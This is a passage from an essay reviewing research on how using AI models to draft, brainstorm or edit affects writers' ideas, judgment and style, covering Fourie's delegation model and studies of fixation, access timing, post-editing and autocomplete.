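*n* = *B* ÷ (*c*ᵥ + *c*ₛ)

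In his example she has forty hours, and each version takes seven hours to produce and one to check against the evidence, so she can examine five. If an LLM cuts production to one hour, she can examine twenty. She keeps the best, so she can expect a better result, but each extra version helps less than the one before. Suppose each version is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of five would then average about 83 and the best of twenty about 95. Even if producing a version took no time, she could examine only forty, because each would still take an hour to check.

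The people who draft most slowly should gain the most from AI. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English that would take a native speaker one hour. He cites Amano and colleagues (2023), who surveyed researchers in eight countries. Among those with one English-language publication, researchers from countries with moderate or low English proficiency were roughly 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to say a journal had rejected their work because of their English. An LLM can remove much of this disadvantage, which has nothing to do with the quality of the research.

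Technique can hold people back too. One of the professionals Guo and colleagues observed had given up on ComfyUI, a program for connecting image models in a diagram, because it was too hard to learn. In Atelier, this person returned to an old idea for an app that would draw stock charts as mountain ranges, and made trial images. O'Reilly likewise says that people who can't program can now build a rough working version of an idea. Without AI, some people would have had no version to revise, whereas defenders of drafting tend to compare an AI draft with the draft someone would have written herself.

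The gain depends on several assumptions, most of which Fourie states. Each version must be a fresh attempt. Drafts from one LLM resemble one another, so the best of twenty improves less than the arithmetic suggests. The author must also judge the versions as well and as quickly as before, and use the time she saves to try different ones. Fourie cites Ransdell and Levy's 1994 study of word processors, in which easier editing led writers to revise more often, but a larger share of their revisions left the meaning of the text unchanged.

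Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of LLM use in over two million preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. After researchers adopted LLMs, their monthly output rose by an estimated 36 to 60 percent, depending on the preprint site. On two of the three sites, it rose by nearly 90 percent among scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions. Fourie, who discusses the study at length, treats these figures cautiously. Software that detects AI text often misclassifies the prose of people writing in a second language, which could create part of the difference between groups. The number of papers also isn't evidence of whether anyone chose a better argument.

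### Which step the AI takes over

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the policy memos he assigns his students "gym tasks, not work tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Like Chiang, he wants students to get the exercise. He sorts whole assignments this way, whereas Fourie sorts the steps within a single piece of writing.

Fourie lists seven tasks that people lump together as writing: putting settled content into sentences, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, generating alternatives, criticising and revising, selecting and verifying, designing the narrative, and practising for next time. He thinks an author can often safely delegate putting settled content into sentences. Delegating the work of making a vague idea explicit is more dangerous, because she forms her judgment by doing it. He imagines a historian whose archive contains a document that the familiar explanation of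 events can't account for. If she asks an LLM for a draft before stating the problem herself, she will usually get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can then edit the draft extensively without ever thinking seriously about the document.

Fourie's economic model gives writing two products, a manuscript now (*Q*) and the author's judgment later (*J*). He treats judgment as human capital, the economists' term for skill that people build up through practice and lose through disuse:

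*J* next year = (1 − δ) × *J* now + *L*(*g*, *r*, *v*, *f*)

Here δ is the share of her judgment that fades in a year, and *L* is what she learns from four activities: putting ideas into words herself (*g*), revising (*r*), verifying claims against sources (*v*) and getting feedback (*f*). How much she learns also depends on the judgment she already has.

The author can delegate two things separately. If she delegates the wording of an account she has already formed, she can try more versions, which improves the manuscript, and she may lose little practice. If she delegates the first attempt to put the problem into words, she reduces *g* directly. She also starts comparing every later version with the LLM's draft and may prefer the versions that resemble it, so the manuscript can suffer too. To weigh the two products, Fourie adds them up:

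*W* = *Q* + ω × *J* next year

The weight ω represents how much someone cares about the author's future judgment. An editor deciding on one submission might set it near zero, but a university teaching first-year students should not. Suppose that having an LLM write the first draft adds 10 points to the manuscript's quality and takes 6 from the author's judgment next year. The result is a net gain of 7 points if ω is 0.5, but a net loss of 2 if ω is 2. Two people could therefore agree about how AI affects a writer and still disagree about whether she should use it. An LLM may also avoid this trade-off by criticising a draft she has already written, if that leads her to revise more and so improves both the manuscript and her judgment.

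Fourie adds that an author may stop too soon when AI gives her a plausible manuscript, instead of a blank page, before she has made any effort. Suppose another attempt would take effort worth 8 and later improve the argument by 10. A patient author would make the attempt, but one who discounts later benefits by 30 percent would value the improvement at 7 and stop. Stopping early is sometimes sensible, since a good draft leaves less to gain from another. Fourie predicts only that people will stop sooner than they would on reflection.

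He concludes that the defensible order is for the author to write her own account first and delegate the language afterward. Before asking for finished prose, she writes down her question, her main claim, the evidence, what she thinks caused what, and what she is unsure of. This account can be clumsy, because its purpose is to give her something of her own to compare with the LLM's text. She can then ask for criticism and help with the language, and she checks the claims against the sources herself.

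Fourie calls this order a heuristic and acknowledges that some of the evidence for it is thin. He cites a review of 86 studies in which people remembered material about 0.40 standard deviations better when they had generated it than when they had read it, but most of those studies tested memory for simple verbal material. In 56 school experiments, writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations, but the experiments didn't show which of his four activities was responsible. His best evidence that AI can improve assisted work while lowering unaided skill comes from school mathematics. He knows of no test of whether a first AI draft biases scholars towards its framing or makes them stop too early. In the experiment closest to his remedy, people who reasoned privately before hearing a persuasive account were barely less persuaded by it. True beginners may also learn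 more from a worked example than from an unaided attempt. Fourie says people should abandon the practice of writing their own account first if it proves to give no protection.

The model also assumes that an author can separate forming an account from wording it. But the economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Fourie accepts that writing forms judgment in this way, and admits that his case for drafts that take little effort works best where composing and judging have little to do with each other, as in describing a settled method. In fiction, the two are almost inseparable. If the writer who found the neighbour in her first draft had followed Fourie's order and set down her own account first, she would have written that the story was about grief. If she had then left the sentences to an LLM,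 she might never have written the lines that changed her mind.

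## Does seeing AI output first narrow the ideas that follow?

Fourie's advice to write one's own account before asking AI for a draft makes sense only if seeing the draft first does some harm. Defenders of drafting predict that seeing it first narrows people's ideas. Psychologists were testing whether human-made examples have this effect decades before LLMs existed.

### How an example takes hold

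In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave people design problems and showed some of them a flawed example solution first. According to *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, a paper on online search, designers who saw such an example tended to build its faults into their own designs, while those who hadn't seen it did not. In a later experiment, telling people not to conform to the examples made no difference.

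Smith and Nicholas Kohn later studied brainstorming, in experiments that Fradera (2011) summarised in *Stuck on your ideas*. Students had twenty minutes to list ways to improve Texas A&M University. In one experiment, each student shared a chat window with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and posted between one and twenty common ideas, for example about food or transport. Students who saw many of these covered fewer categories, and their ideas were less novel. But they listed about as many ideas in total, because they explored the categories they covered in more depth.

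A narrower search isn't always a loss. A student who thinks of six improvements to the bus service has explored fewer topics, but she has developed an idea, which is what defenders of drafting want people to do. The narrowing hurts her if buses were a poor topic, or if she would otherwise have moved on to something better.

In *How the group affects the mind*, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) proposed that people generate ideas through a repeated two-stage search, a theory they called search for ideas in associative memory (SIAM). A person first activates some of what they know, such as how to get to campus, and then produces ideas from it. Attempts that yield nothing help determine how the search continues. Other people's ideas can help activate relevant knowledge, but having to take turns with other people interferes with both stages.

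On this theory, timing should matter. Someone who reads "run more buses" before she has thought of anything starts by thinking about buses. If she reads it after running out of ideas about food, it gives her a new topic without displacing her own ideas. If she reads it while ideas are still coming easily, it may make her lose her train of thought. In *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, researchers who simulated this kind of memory on a computer recommended that people alternate between working alone and working in a group.

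Not every study of human examples supports delaying them, however. In a 2013 study by Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, cited in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), early and repeated exposure to examples improved creative work. Fixation can also wear off. In Kohn and Smith's last experiment, some students who had been reading common ideas spent five minutes on an unrelated task halfway through. In the second half they had 86 percent more ideas, in 57 percent more categories, than students who carried on without a break. The break didn't help students who hadn't seen the common ideas, which fits the view that breaks help people forget a misleading example. But Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

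An LLM might fixate people more than a classmate would, because it can supply twenty common ideas in one reply, usually well expressed. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which users were reluctant to challenge a good first output. Car designers told Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Inkspire*, that AI images looked "too complete" to build on, so they often had to either use a design as it was or discard it. However, *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), a pilot with 62 people, found that people listing uses for objects were about as original with a GPT-4 partner as with a human one.

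### From the example to the AI's images

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on fixation with an image generator. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had twenty minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Twenty worked unaided, twenty could search Google Images, and twenty could use Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023. Everyone first saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers tracked.

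Two raters counted how many of those features reappeared in each sketch. They also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds. A participant's variety score depended on how many kinds she drew, and her originality score on how few other people drew the same kinds. Converted from the researchers' statistical estimates into plainer units, the results were roughly these:

| | Unaided | Image search | Midjourney |
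|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the example (of 14) | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Number of sketches (unaided = 100) | 100 | 61 | 81 |
| Variety (unaided = 100) | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The evidence is strongest for fixation. Under the researchers' model, people using Midjourney almost certainly copied more of the robot than people working unaided, though people using image search copied nearly as much as the Midjourney users. The evidence that people using AI had fewer, less varied and less original ideas is weaker than the abstract suggests. People using Midjourney plausibly made anywhere from half as many sketches as the unaided group to about a third more. Once the researchers allowed for time spent drawing, Midjourney had no clear effect on the number of sketches, so people probably drew less because they were busy prompting. The researchers themselves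 call the differences in originality negligible.

Image search reduced the number and variety of sketches more than Midjourney did, so the harm is not unique to AI. Looking at any stream of pictures during a twenty-minute task may cause it.

Some of the fixation also came from the participants themselves. Their prompts averaged three and a half words, and 78 of the 117 mentioned robots or repeated words from the brief, such as "kind" and "caring." Humanoid robots appeared in 44 percent of Midjourney's images. The more features of the example those images contained, the more the next sketch tended to contain (a correlation of 0.56). One participant described the method as "kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit."

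Some participants moved away from the example robot but then settled on something Midjourney had made, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess," got pictures of women, and drew three similar faces that closely followed them. Counting robot features misses this, so the count understates how closely people were following the AI. But the three faces might also show an idea starting to develop, and earlier research cited by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that people working unaided can get stuck on their own first idea too. Another participant went from dragons to an Einstein-like robot and then to an abstract figure that looked nothing like the example.

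Lin and colleagues describe a second early experiment, by Bordas and colleagues, in which people used ChatGPT 3.5 to work out how to protect an egg dropped from ten metres. By Lin and colleagues' account, participants had more ideas than they would have had without ChatGPT, but they fixated on particular solutions.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues did not assign people to see the AI's images at different times. People in the Midjourney group made only 10 of their 92 sketches before their first prompt, so we can't tell from this experiment whether waiting to use the AI would have helped.

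### Three ideas first

Qin and colleagues did vary when people could use AI. They recruited 60 people online and asked them for points supporting a health claim, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions or that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to write at least three points of their own before they could open it. Both groups could submit points that GPT-4 had helped with.

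The AI-first group submitted 3.87 ideas on average and the own-first group 5.57. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about six times in a hundred (*p* = .063), which just misses the usual cutoff of five in a hundred. The researchers nevertheless write in their abstract that using LLMs from the beginning "reduced the number of original ideas." The count also did not measure originality, because it included every distinct idea, whether or not GPT-4 had supplied it.

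The rules may explain part of the gap. People in the own-first group had to write three ideas before they saw any of GPT-4's, so any ideas they took from it added to those three. People in the AI-first group could reach the minimum of three with GPT-4's help and stop. The own-first group also worked longer, an average of 711 seconds compared with 575. It submitted 44 percent more ideas in 24 percent more time, or about 16 percent more ideas per minute.

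Timing had a clearer effect on how closely people's ideas resembled GPT-4's. The similarity score was 0.90 in the AI-first group and 0.65 in the own-first group, a difference of 0.75 standard deviations (*p* = .006). The reported *t* statistic of 4.78 looks like a misprint. The reported means and spreads give about 2.9, which fits the *p* value.

The score depends on how many suggestions GPT-4 gave a participant as well as how similar the idea was to them, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean that people copied 90 percent of their ideas. For each idea, the researchers calculated its similarity to every suggestion GPT-4 had given that participant, squared these figures, added them up and took the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to every suggestion scores 0.6 if there were four suggestions and 0.9 if there were nine. The AI-first group could therefore have scored higher partly because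 they asked GPT-4 for more suggestions.

Some of the difference also follows from the design, because people in the own-first group wrote at least three ideas before they had anything to copy. This shows that writing first is useful for keeping some ideas independent of the LLM. To show that it also makes people's later ideas more independent, the researchers would have had to compare the ideas the two groups added after seeing GPT-4's suggestions.

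Timing had no significant effect on how much each person's ideas differed from one another, which is the measure closest to the prediction. The AI-first group's ideas were, if anything, slightly more varied (*d* = 0.35, *p* = .19).

Timing affected people's feelings about the work more consistently. During the task, average creative self-efficacy fell from 5.09 to 4.63 out of 7 in the AI-first group, and barely changed in the own-first group, which ended at 5.30. One AI-first participant wrote that the speed of the AI "makes me feel like there is no point in putting in the thought." Qin and colleagues propose that working alone first gives people a greater sense of control, which leads to more ownership, then more confidence, and then more ideas. But they asked about control, ownership and confidence after the task, when having come up with more ideas may have made people feel more confident.

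The task is also very different from writing a story. There are only so many good reasons why sleepiness might be bad for one's health, and GPT-4 will list many of them, so overlap with its list is weak evidence of poor thinking. The same degree of overlap between a novelist's plot and GPT-4's would be more concerning.

### Later trials of order

Two larger trials published in 2026 compare early with late access to AI, though neither repeats Qin and colleagues' design. The researchers in both trials registered their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data.

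Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. They read seven documents and wrote an essay justifying their decision. Some could use GPT-4o only in the first third of the session, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Sessions lasted ten or thirty minutes. Participants earned points for valid arguments from a fixed list, references to the documents and judgments about how trustworthy the documents were.

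| Average essay score | First third | Throughout | Last third | No LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had GPT-4o early did significantly better than people who got it late. With thirty minutes the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly, so the researchers' claim that early access "impaired" performance is too strong for the essays. There is better evidence that how much extra time helped depended on when people had GPT-4o. People who started without it gained three to four points from the longer session, while people who started with it gained about one point or less.

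This comparison is fairer than Qin and colleagues' in one respect, because the early and late groups in the thirty-minute sessions both had ten minutes with GPT-4o and twenty without it. The early group seems to have gained little from its twenty minutes alone. Its essays contained only 0.84 more valid arguments than those of the ten-minute early group, whereas the late group's contained 2.67 more. Perhaps people who already had a competent account of the dispute saw less reason to return to the documents, which would be the early stopping that Fourie predicts.

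Late access to GPT-4o also broadened some essays after people had formed their own view, which is broadly consistent with SIAM. Among people with thirty minutes, those who got GPT-4o at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, with about the same number of arguments. Eight of the people with late access had argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that GPT-4o had also given. But the task tested critical thinking, and arguments that weren't on the researchers' list received no credit, however original they were.

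In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks like the opposite of Qin and colleagues'. They asked 148 teams of three students to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and 10 minutes checking the result. Some teams could use DeepSeek V3.2, an LLM, only while collecting ideas, and others only while choosing and developing them. Four experts rated the proposals blind.

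Teams with early access to the LLM averaged 4.88, teams with late access 4.52, and teams without AI 4.39. The advantage of early over late access (*g* = 0.62) remained significant after the preregistered correction for multiple comparisons, but not after the strictest corrections the researchers tried. Teams that had the LLM throughout did as well as teams that had it early.

Early access to AI changed where the ideas came from. When these teams began choosing, their notes held about 20 distinct ideas, compared with 4 in teams without AI. But only 1.3 of the 20 were the team's own, compared with 3.9 in teams without AI. This resembles the trade-off in Fourie's model, with more ideas to choose from but fewer of the team's own. However, the notes may undercount students' own ideas, because students may have discussed some without writing them down, and they had less reason to record an idea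 after reading a better one on the screen.

The final proposals showed no narrowing by the researchers' measure. Ideas within a submission differed slightly more with AI than without it, and the increase was almost identical whether teams got access early or late. The measure compares wording within one team's work, so it can't show whether different teams' proposals became more alike.

The late-access teams spent 15 minutes on their own ideas before seeing any from an LLM, as Qin and colleagues recommend. Only 11 percent of the ideas in their notes reached the submission, compared with 32 percent in teams without AI. Although they were supposed to be choosing, they used 29 percent of their requests to ask for new options. Working alone first gave them ideas of their own to compare with the LLM's text, as Fourie hoped, but they still dropped most of those ideas. The experts did not rate proposals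 that began in the first stage any higher than later ones, so the teams may have lost little by dropping their early ideas.

Huang and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with Qin and colleagues'. Both of Qin's groups received GPT-4 while they were still collecting ideas, whereas Huang's late teams received DeepSeek after they should have stopped. An early idea has to be weighed against the others, while a late one may go straight into the proposal. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't fully separate the effect of receiving the LLM after the choice from the effect of receiving it later. The LLM's instructions also changed between stages, from supplying as many ideas as possible to refining them. A direct test would give some teams the LLM halfway through the first stage.

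None of this replicates Qin and colleagues' study. The most consistent finding across the three trials is narrower, that people who start with an LLM add less that is independent of it. The results differ on whether the finished ideas are worse. Product teams and essayists in a hurry did best with early access, while essayists with more time may have done better starting alone. The longest task lasted forty minutes, too short to follow an idea through several drafts, as the writer who found her neighbour did.

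Even so, few studies are designed to test whether seeing AI output first narrows people's later ideas. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, but in 46 of them the LLM supplied all of the ideas, so there were no human ideas to narrow.

Smaller studies suggest that how people treat AI output may matter as much as when they see it. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), beginners making music often adopted what the AI gave them without exploring many alternatives, and one said that AI may make people "throw away ideas that could have been good." Another team generated musical clips and discarded them, but still took ideas from them.

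*How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) compares writing sessions by 29 people. Sessions in which the writer and the AI built on each other's ideas produced the most new ideas, followed closely by sessions in which writers worked mostly alone. Sessions in which most new ideas came from the AI produced the fewest. The researchers sorted the sessions by what people did, so writers with more ideas may simply have been more likely to take the lead. The kind of assistant did not alone determine how people worked with it. Some participants had one that asked questions instead of supplying text, but two people used its questions as suggestions for their next sentence.

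## Is revising an AI draft a substitute for writing one?

Someone who starts from an AI draft can still change every word of it. If revising it led her to the ideas she would have found by writing her own, she would lose little by starting from it. Defenders of drafting predict that revising won't lead her to those ideas, and that her work will be less creative as a result. Revising a machine's draft, which researchers call post-editing (a term from machine translation), seems to be a common way to use an LLM. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), most participants had the AI write a first draft and saw their own role as refining it.

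### Editing a poem, or taking turns

The closest test of the prediction used poetry. McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024), in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*, asked 96 people to write eight lines in two stanzas, with no time limit. Half wrote alone. The others received a finished poem from a computer program and could edit it freely or delete it and start again. They could also pick from a list of alternatives for each line, which changed to suit their edits. Ten published poets rated the creativity of every poem from 1 to 40 without knowing how it was written. They also rated 50 poems the program had written by itself.

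In a follow-up with 152 people, some again wrote alone, some again edited, and a new group co-created poems with the program. Each person in this group chose a theme from a list (such as "sorrow, longing, admiration") and wrote the first line, the program wrote the next, and they alternated until the poem was complete. The person could also edit any line at any time.

| Poets' average rating (1 to 40) | Original experiment | Follow-up |
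|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 9.5 | not tested |
| Person editing the program's poem | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Person and program taking turns | not tested | 14.7 |
| Person alone | 18.2 | 15.7 |

The editors could have deleted the poem and done everything the lone writers did, but they scored 5.7 points lower in the original experiment, or about 1.2 standard deviations. McGuire and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which people adjust too little from whatever they see first. The payment may also have contributed, because everyone earned the same £2.50 and the editors, who already had a finished poem, could collect it sooner.

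The program was much weaker than an LLM. It was an older kind of neural network, trained on ordinary web prose. For each line, it generated 2,048 candidates and kept the one that best fitted the rhyme, the theme and a few other criteria. Editing raised the poems' scores by about three points, but the editors had started with drafts that were probably well below what they could have written alone. The experiment shows that people don't fully repair a weak draft, even when they are free to throw it away. Someone who edits a strong draft might do as well as they would alone, or better. McGuire and colleagues say that researchers still need to check their results with newer systems such as GPT-4o.

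The follow-up is better evidence about taking turns. Editors scored 3.2 points below lone writers. Co-creators scored about 2.2 points above editors (*p* = .026) and only one point below lone writers, a difference that was not significant. The researchers conclude that the deficit "dissipates" when people co-create, which is a little strong. With about 50 people in each group, the scores are compatible with co-creators doing anywhere from one point better than lone writers to three points worse. So co-creation probably beats editing, but it may not eliminate the whole deficit.

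It is also unclear why the co-creators did better. They chose their theme, while the editors' poems had themes picked at random, and they wrote the opening line and then every other line. If ideas come from writing, people who write half a poem should do better than people who don't have to write any of it. Letting editors choose the theme before the program writes the poem would show how much of the gain came from that choice.

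McGuire and colleagues explain the gain by creative self-efficacy. In their account, an editor reacts to work that already has a direction, so she sees her job as correcting it and doubts that she has ideas to offer. A co-creator sets the direction herself, which makes her feel more capable and so explore more. Consistent with this, self-efficacy averaged 4.7 out of 7 among lone writers, 4.6 among co-creators and 3.7 among editors. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that self-efficacy accounts for 0.78 of the co-creators' 2.2-point advantage, or roughly a third.

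But the questionnaire included statements such as "I was good at coming up with ideas for the poem." An editor who disagreed may have been right, since the program had supplied most of the ideas. And as in Qin and colleagues' study, doing well may have made people feel more capable. To show that confidence improves the poems, researchers would have to raise some people's confidence without changing how much of the poem they write.

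### Reactive writing

Autocomplete is also a form of turn-taking, since the writer types and the program continues. Yet Bhat and colleagues found that it left people thinking less about what they wanted to say. To see how, the researchers replayed each of their 19 interviewees' writing sessions, with the suggestions appearing as they originally had, and paused to ask what the writer had been thinking. They used the answers to describe what they call reactive writing, in which judging suggestions displaces generating ideas.

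Bhat and colleagues describe three steps. A suggestion appears while the writer is still working out a sentence, and she stops to read it (attention capture). She then decides whether to keep it, based mostly on whether she agrees with it (agreement-governed inclusion). If she keeps it, she changes the wording and adds examples from her own life (post-hoc personalisation). Much of her effort therefore goes into supporting a point she didn't think of.

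One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms, such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because they "weren't wrong." The participant then rewrote the suggestions, partly to avoid feeling like they were copying. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," they said. Another participant deleted "overall" from the claim that social media was good for society overall, because they had begun to doubt that the benefits outweighed the harms. That one-word edit took some thought, but it qualified the assistant's claim rather than replacing it.

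Suggestions also sometimes influenced participants who rejected them. One participant disliked the assistant's cheerful view of social media and wrote counterarguments, but these were still about topics the assistant had raised. Others were grateful for the prompting, including one who said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech. These participants were developing ideas, as defenders of drafting want them to, but the ideas often came from the assistant.

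One participant admitted drifting from a neutral position but still felt in control, since it was always possible to take a sentence back. The writers could reject any sentence, but they could not control which ideas the assistant suggested, and they had no way to compare its suggestions with the thoughts it had interrupted.

The 1,291 logged sessions came from an earlier experiment. People wrote without AI in 462 of them, with an assistant that favoured social media in 423, and with one that was critical of it in 406. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a session that lasted a little over four minutes. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds if people writing alone had received them when they paused.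 People with an assistant presumably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

Writers who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had almost four times the odds of mentioning it. For a topic that 20 percent of writers would otherwise mention, that would mean an increase to about 50 percent. When only words the writers typed themselves were counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would mean an increase from 20 percent to about 29 percent. Some of this association must reflect the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant based them on what the person had already typed. Someone writing about loneliness, for example, would have seen more suggestions about loneliness.

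Comparing the groups avoids most of that problem, because the experiment assigned people to an assistant at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, and both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. The one-sided suggestions probably exaggerated the shift. The interruptions depended less on the assistant's opinions, and a current LLM that offered text at every pause would presumably interrupt people just as often.

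An opinion piece about social media may also encourage this way of working. Most people already hold some view of the subject, so they can quickly tell whether they agree with a sentence about it. A novelist has to judge instead whether a detail, such as a neighbour keeping a key, suits the story, and early on she may not know.

The co-creators in McGuire and colleagues' study didn't seem to suffer in the same way, perhaps because they had to finish a line before the program offered the next one, and then write another themselves. The people using autocomplete often had only half a sentence in mind when the suggestion appeared. They could also accept one suggestion after another, and two of them said they eventually did so without reading to the end.

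### Getting one's own voice back

Editing ought to help most with wording, because a writer can usually hear when a sentence doesn't sound like her. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* Each person chose six out of eight kinds of writing in which their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They began each piece by noting details to include, such as where a couple had met. They then wrote some of the pieces alone. For the others, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into a draft, and they had at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

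The researchers measured style with embeddings from a program that places texts by the same author close together even when the subjects differ. By this measure, editing moved the drafts towards the editor's own unaided style (*g* = 0.55) and away from the LLM's (*g* = −0.41), but the edited texts were still much closer to the LLM's style than to the editor's, by 1.43 standard deviations.

Edited texts by different people were also far more alike than their unaided texts (*g* = 1.42), although less alike than the unedited drafts. On average, a person's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to the person's own unaided writing. Editors made different changes but left much the same things unchanged.

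Some of the most effective edits were small. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and shortened a tribute to a man's boundless generosity to "an amazing man." Spelling mistakes and odd punctuation, intentional or not, also brought the text closer to the editor's own style. Other people added phrases that a critic might have attributed to the LLM, such as "She will forever be a part of our lives," so removing clichés would not have made everyone sound more like themselves.

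Despite the remaining difference, the editors rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written alone (*g* = 0.01), and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an LLM's draft for such writing in future. Perhaps they missed features that the program detected, or those features don't matter to them. The program's scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings (0.24). The program may also have exaggerated the gap, because nobody both wrote a piece alone and edited an LLM's draft of the same piece. It might have compared someone's edited wedding vows with an apology she wrote alone, and people write those in somewhat different styles.

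All of these measurements concern style, not ideas. Everyone listed the content before writing, whichever method they used, and the researchers didn't check whether anything new came up later. How much a eulogy sounds like its writer doesn't show whether it contains a memory only she has, or anything beyond her notes. Flower and Hayes would mainly want to know whether the people who wrote alone changed their plans while finding the words, and measuring style doesn't show that.

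A writer's sense that a text is theirs doesn't show whether revising an AI draft can substitute for writing one. In interviews for *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a professional writer distinguished owning a text's style from owning its content, and could not claim a draft so far from their own style. Writers who weren't professionals tended to feel that a draft was theirs as long as the AI was expanding on their ideas. Several participants would claim a draft only after they had spent a long time editing it, but a person could spend that time polishing sentences without reconsidering what they say.

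### What editors leave alone

Keystroke records show more directly what people do to a draft. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) had 297 people with a background in computer science each edit three research paper abstracts. Some received the published abstracts, and others received versions written by GPT-4o. Only some knew whether a person or an AI had written the text. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one and voted to accept or reject it. Participants could earn a $15 bonus, equal to their base pay, if the reviewers accepted their work.

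Editors who didn't know the source changed less of the AI's text, about 245 characters on average compared with 310 in the human abstracts. They also found the AI's abstracts easier to read, and people made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. This fits the Conversable Economist post's suggestion that correct syntax makes it harder to see what needs work. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI's text more than the human text. The lighter editing did no clear harm, since reviewers accepted 71 percent of the edited AI abstracts and 73 percent of the edited human ones, a difference that was not significant.

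Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed 869 of these editing sessions. They grouped the keystrokes into bursts of related changes and sorted the bursts by what the editor was doing. About 30 percent replaced words or phrases, 28 percent added text, 23 percent removed it and 19 percent restructured a passage. Restructuring is closest to what the writer with four drafts did when she rebuilt her story around the neighbour, but these editors usually reworked only a sentence or two.

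The researchers also used software to score the abstracts for qualities such as how clearly each sentence shows who is doing what. Before editing, the AI's abstracts had clearer sentences than the human ones but weaker connections between sentences. Editors made an average of roughly 300 individual edits per session, but the AI abstracts still had weaker connections and the human ones still had less clear sentences. The editors seem to have largely accepted the organisation of whatever text they received, so an AI draft may be no harder to rethink than a draft by another person. This supports Furze's comparison of an AI draft with one by a friend.

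Da Silva and colleagues also report that editing improved the weakest passages and harmed the strongest. Some of this would happen by chance, because a passage with an extreme score tends to score closer to average after almost any change.

When editors with at least a master's degree knew that an AI had written the text, the share of bursts that restructured it fell by 16 percentage points, and the share that replaced words or phrases rose by 19 points. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to stigma. Another possible explanation is that people who know a text came from an AI look for words that give it away. In either case, labeling a draft as AI-written may lead writers to change its vocabulary when its argument needs attention.

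The editors were summarising research they had not done. They had an extract from the paper to refer to, and their job was to present its findings well, so they had little reason to develop an idea of their own. A researcher editing a summary of her own paper might restructure more. She might also notice that the AI had left out the result she cared about most, since another editor would be unlikely to know which result that was.

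### When editing makes no difference

Revising what an AI writes does not always make it more creative. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity*, Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to solve everyday and commercial problems, such as choosing a present for a teenager or making a toy. Judges rated the ideas of people using ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, as more creative than those of people who searched the web or worked unaided. In several of their analyses, ideas from ChatGPT received similar ratings whether or not people had modified them.

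The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers who check published studies, re-analysed the data and obtained the same main results (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*). For one experiment, the researchers also used the time people took as a rough measure of the effort they put into modifying ChatGPT's ideas. People who took longer did not have more creative ideas (*r* = −0.079, *p* = .449). The researchers conclude that human effort adds nothing to the creativity of ChatGPT's contribution.

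That goes further than the evidence. Judging by the statistics, about 94 people used ChatGPT in that experiment, which is enough to make a strong benefit of extra time unlikely, but a slight one is still possible. Time is also a poor measure of effort. A person might take longer because she is improving an idea, can't decide between two, or is taking a break. People also chose how long to spend, and those with the weakest ideas may have worked longest, which would hide any benefit of the work.

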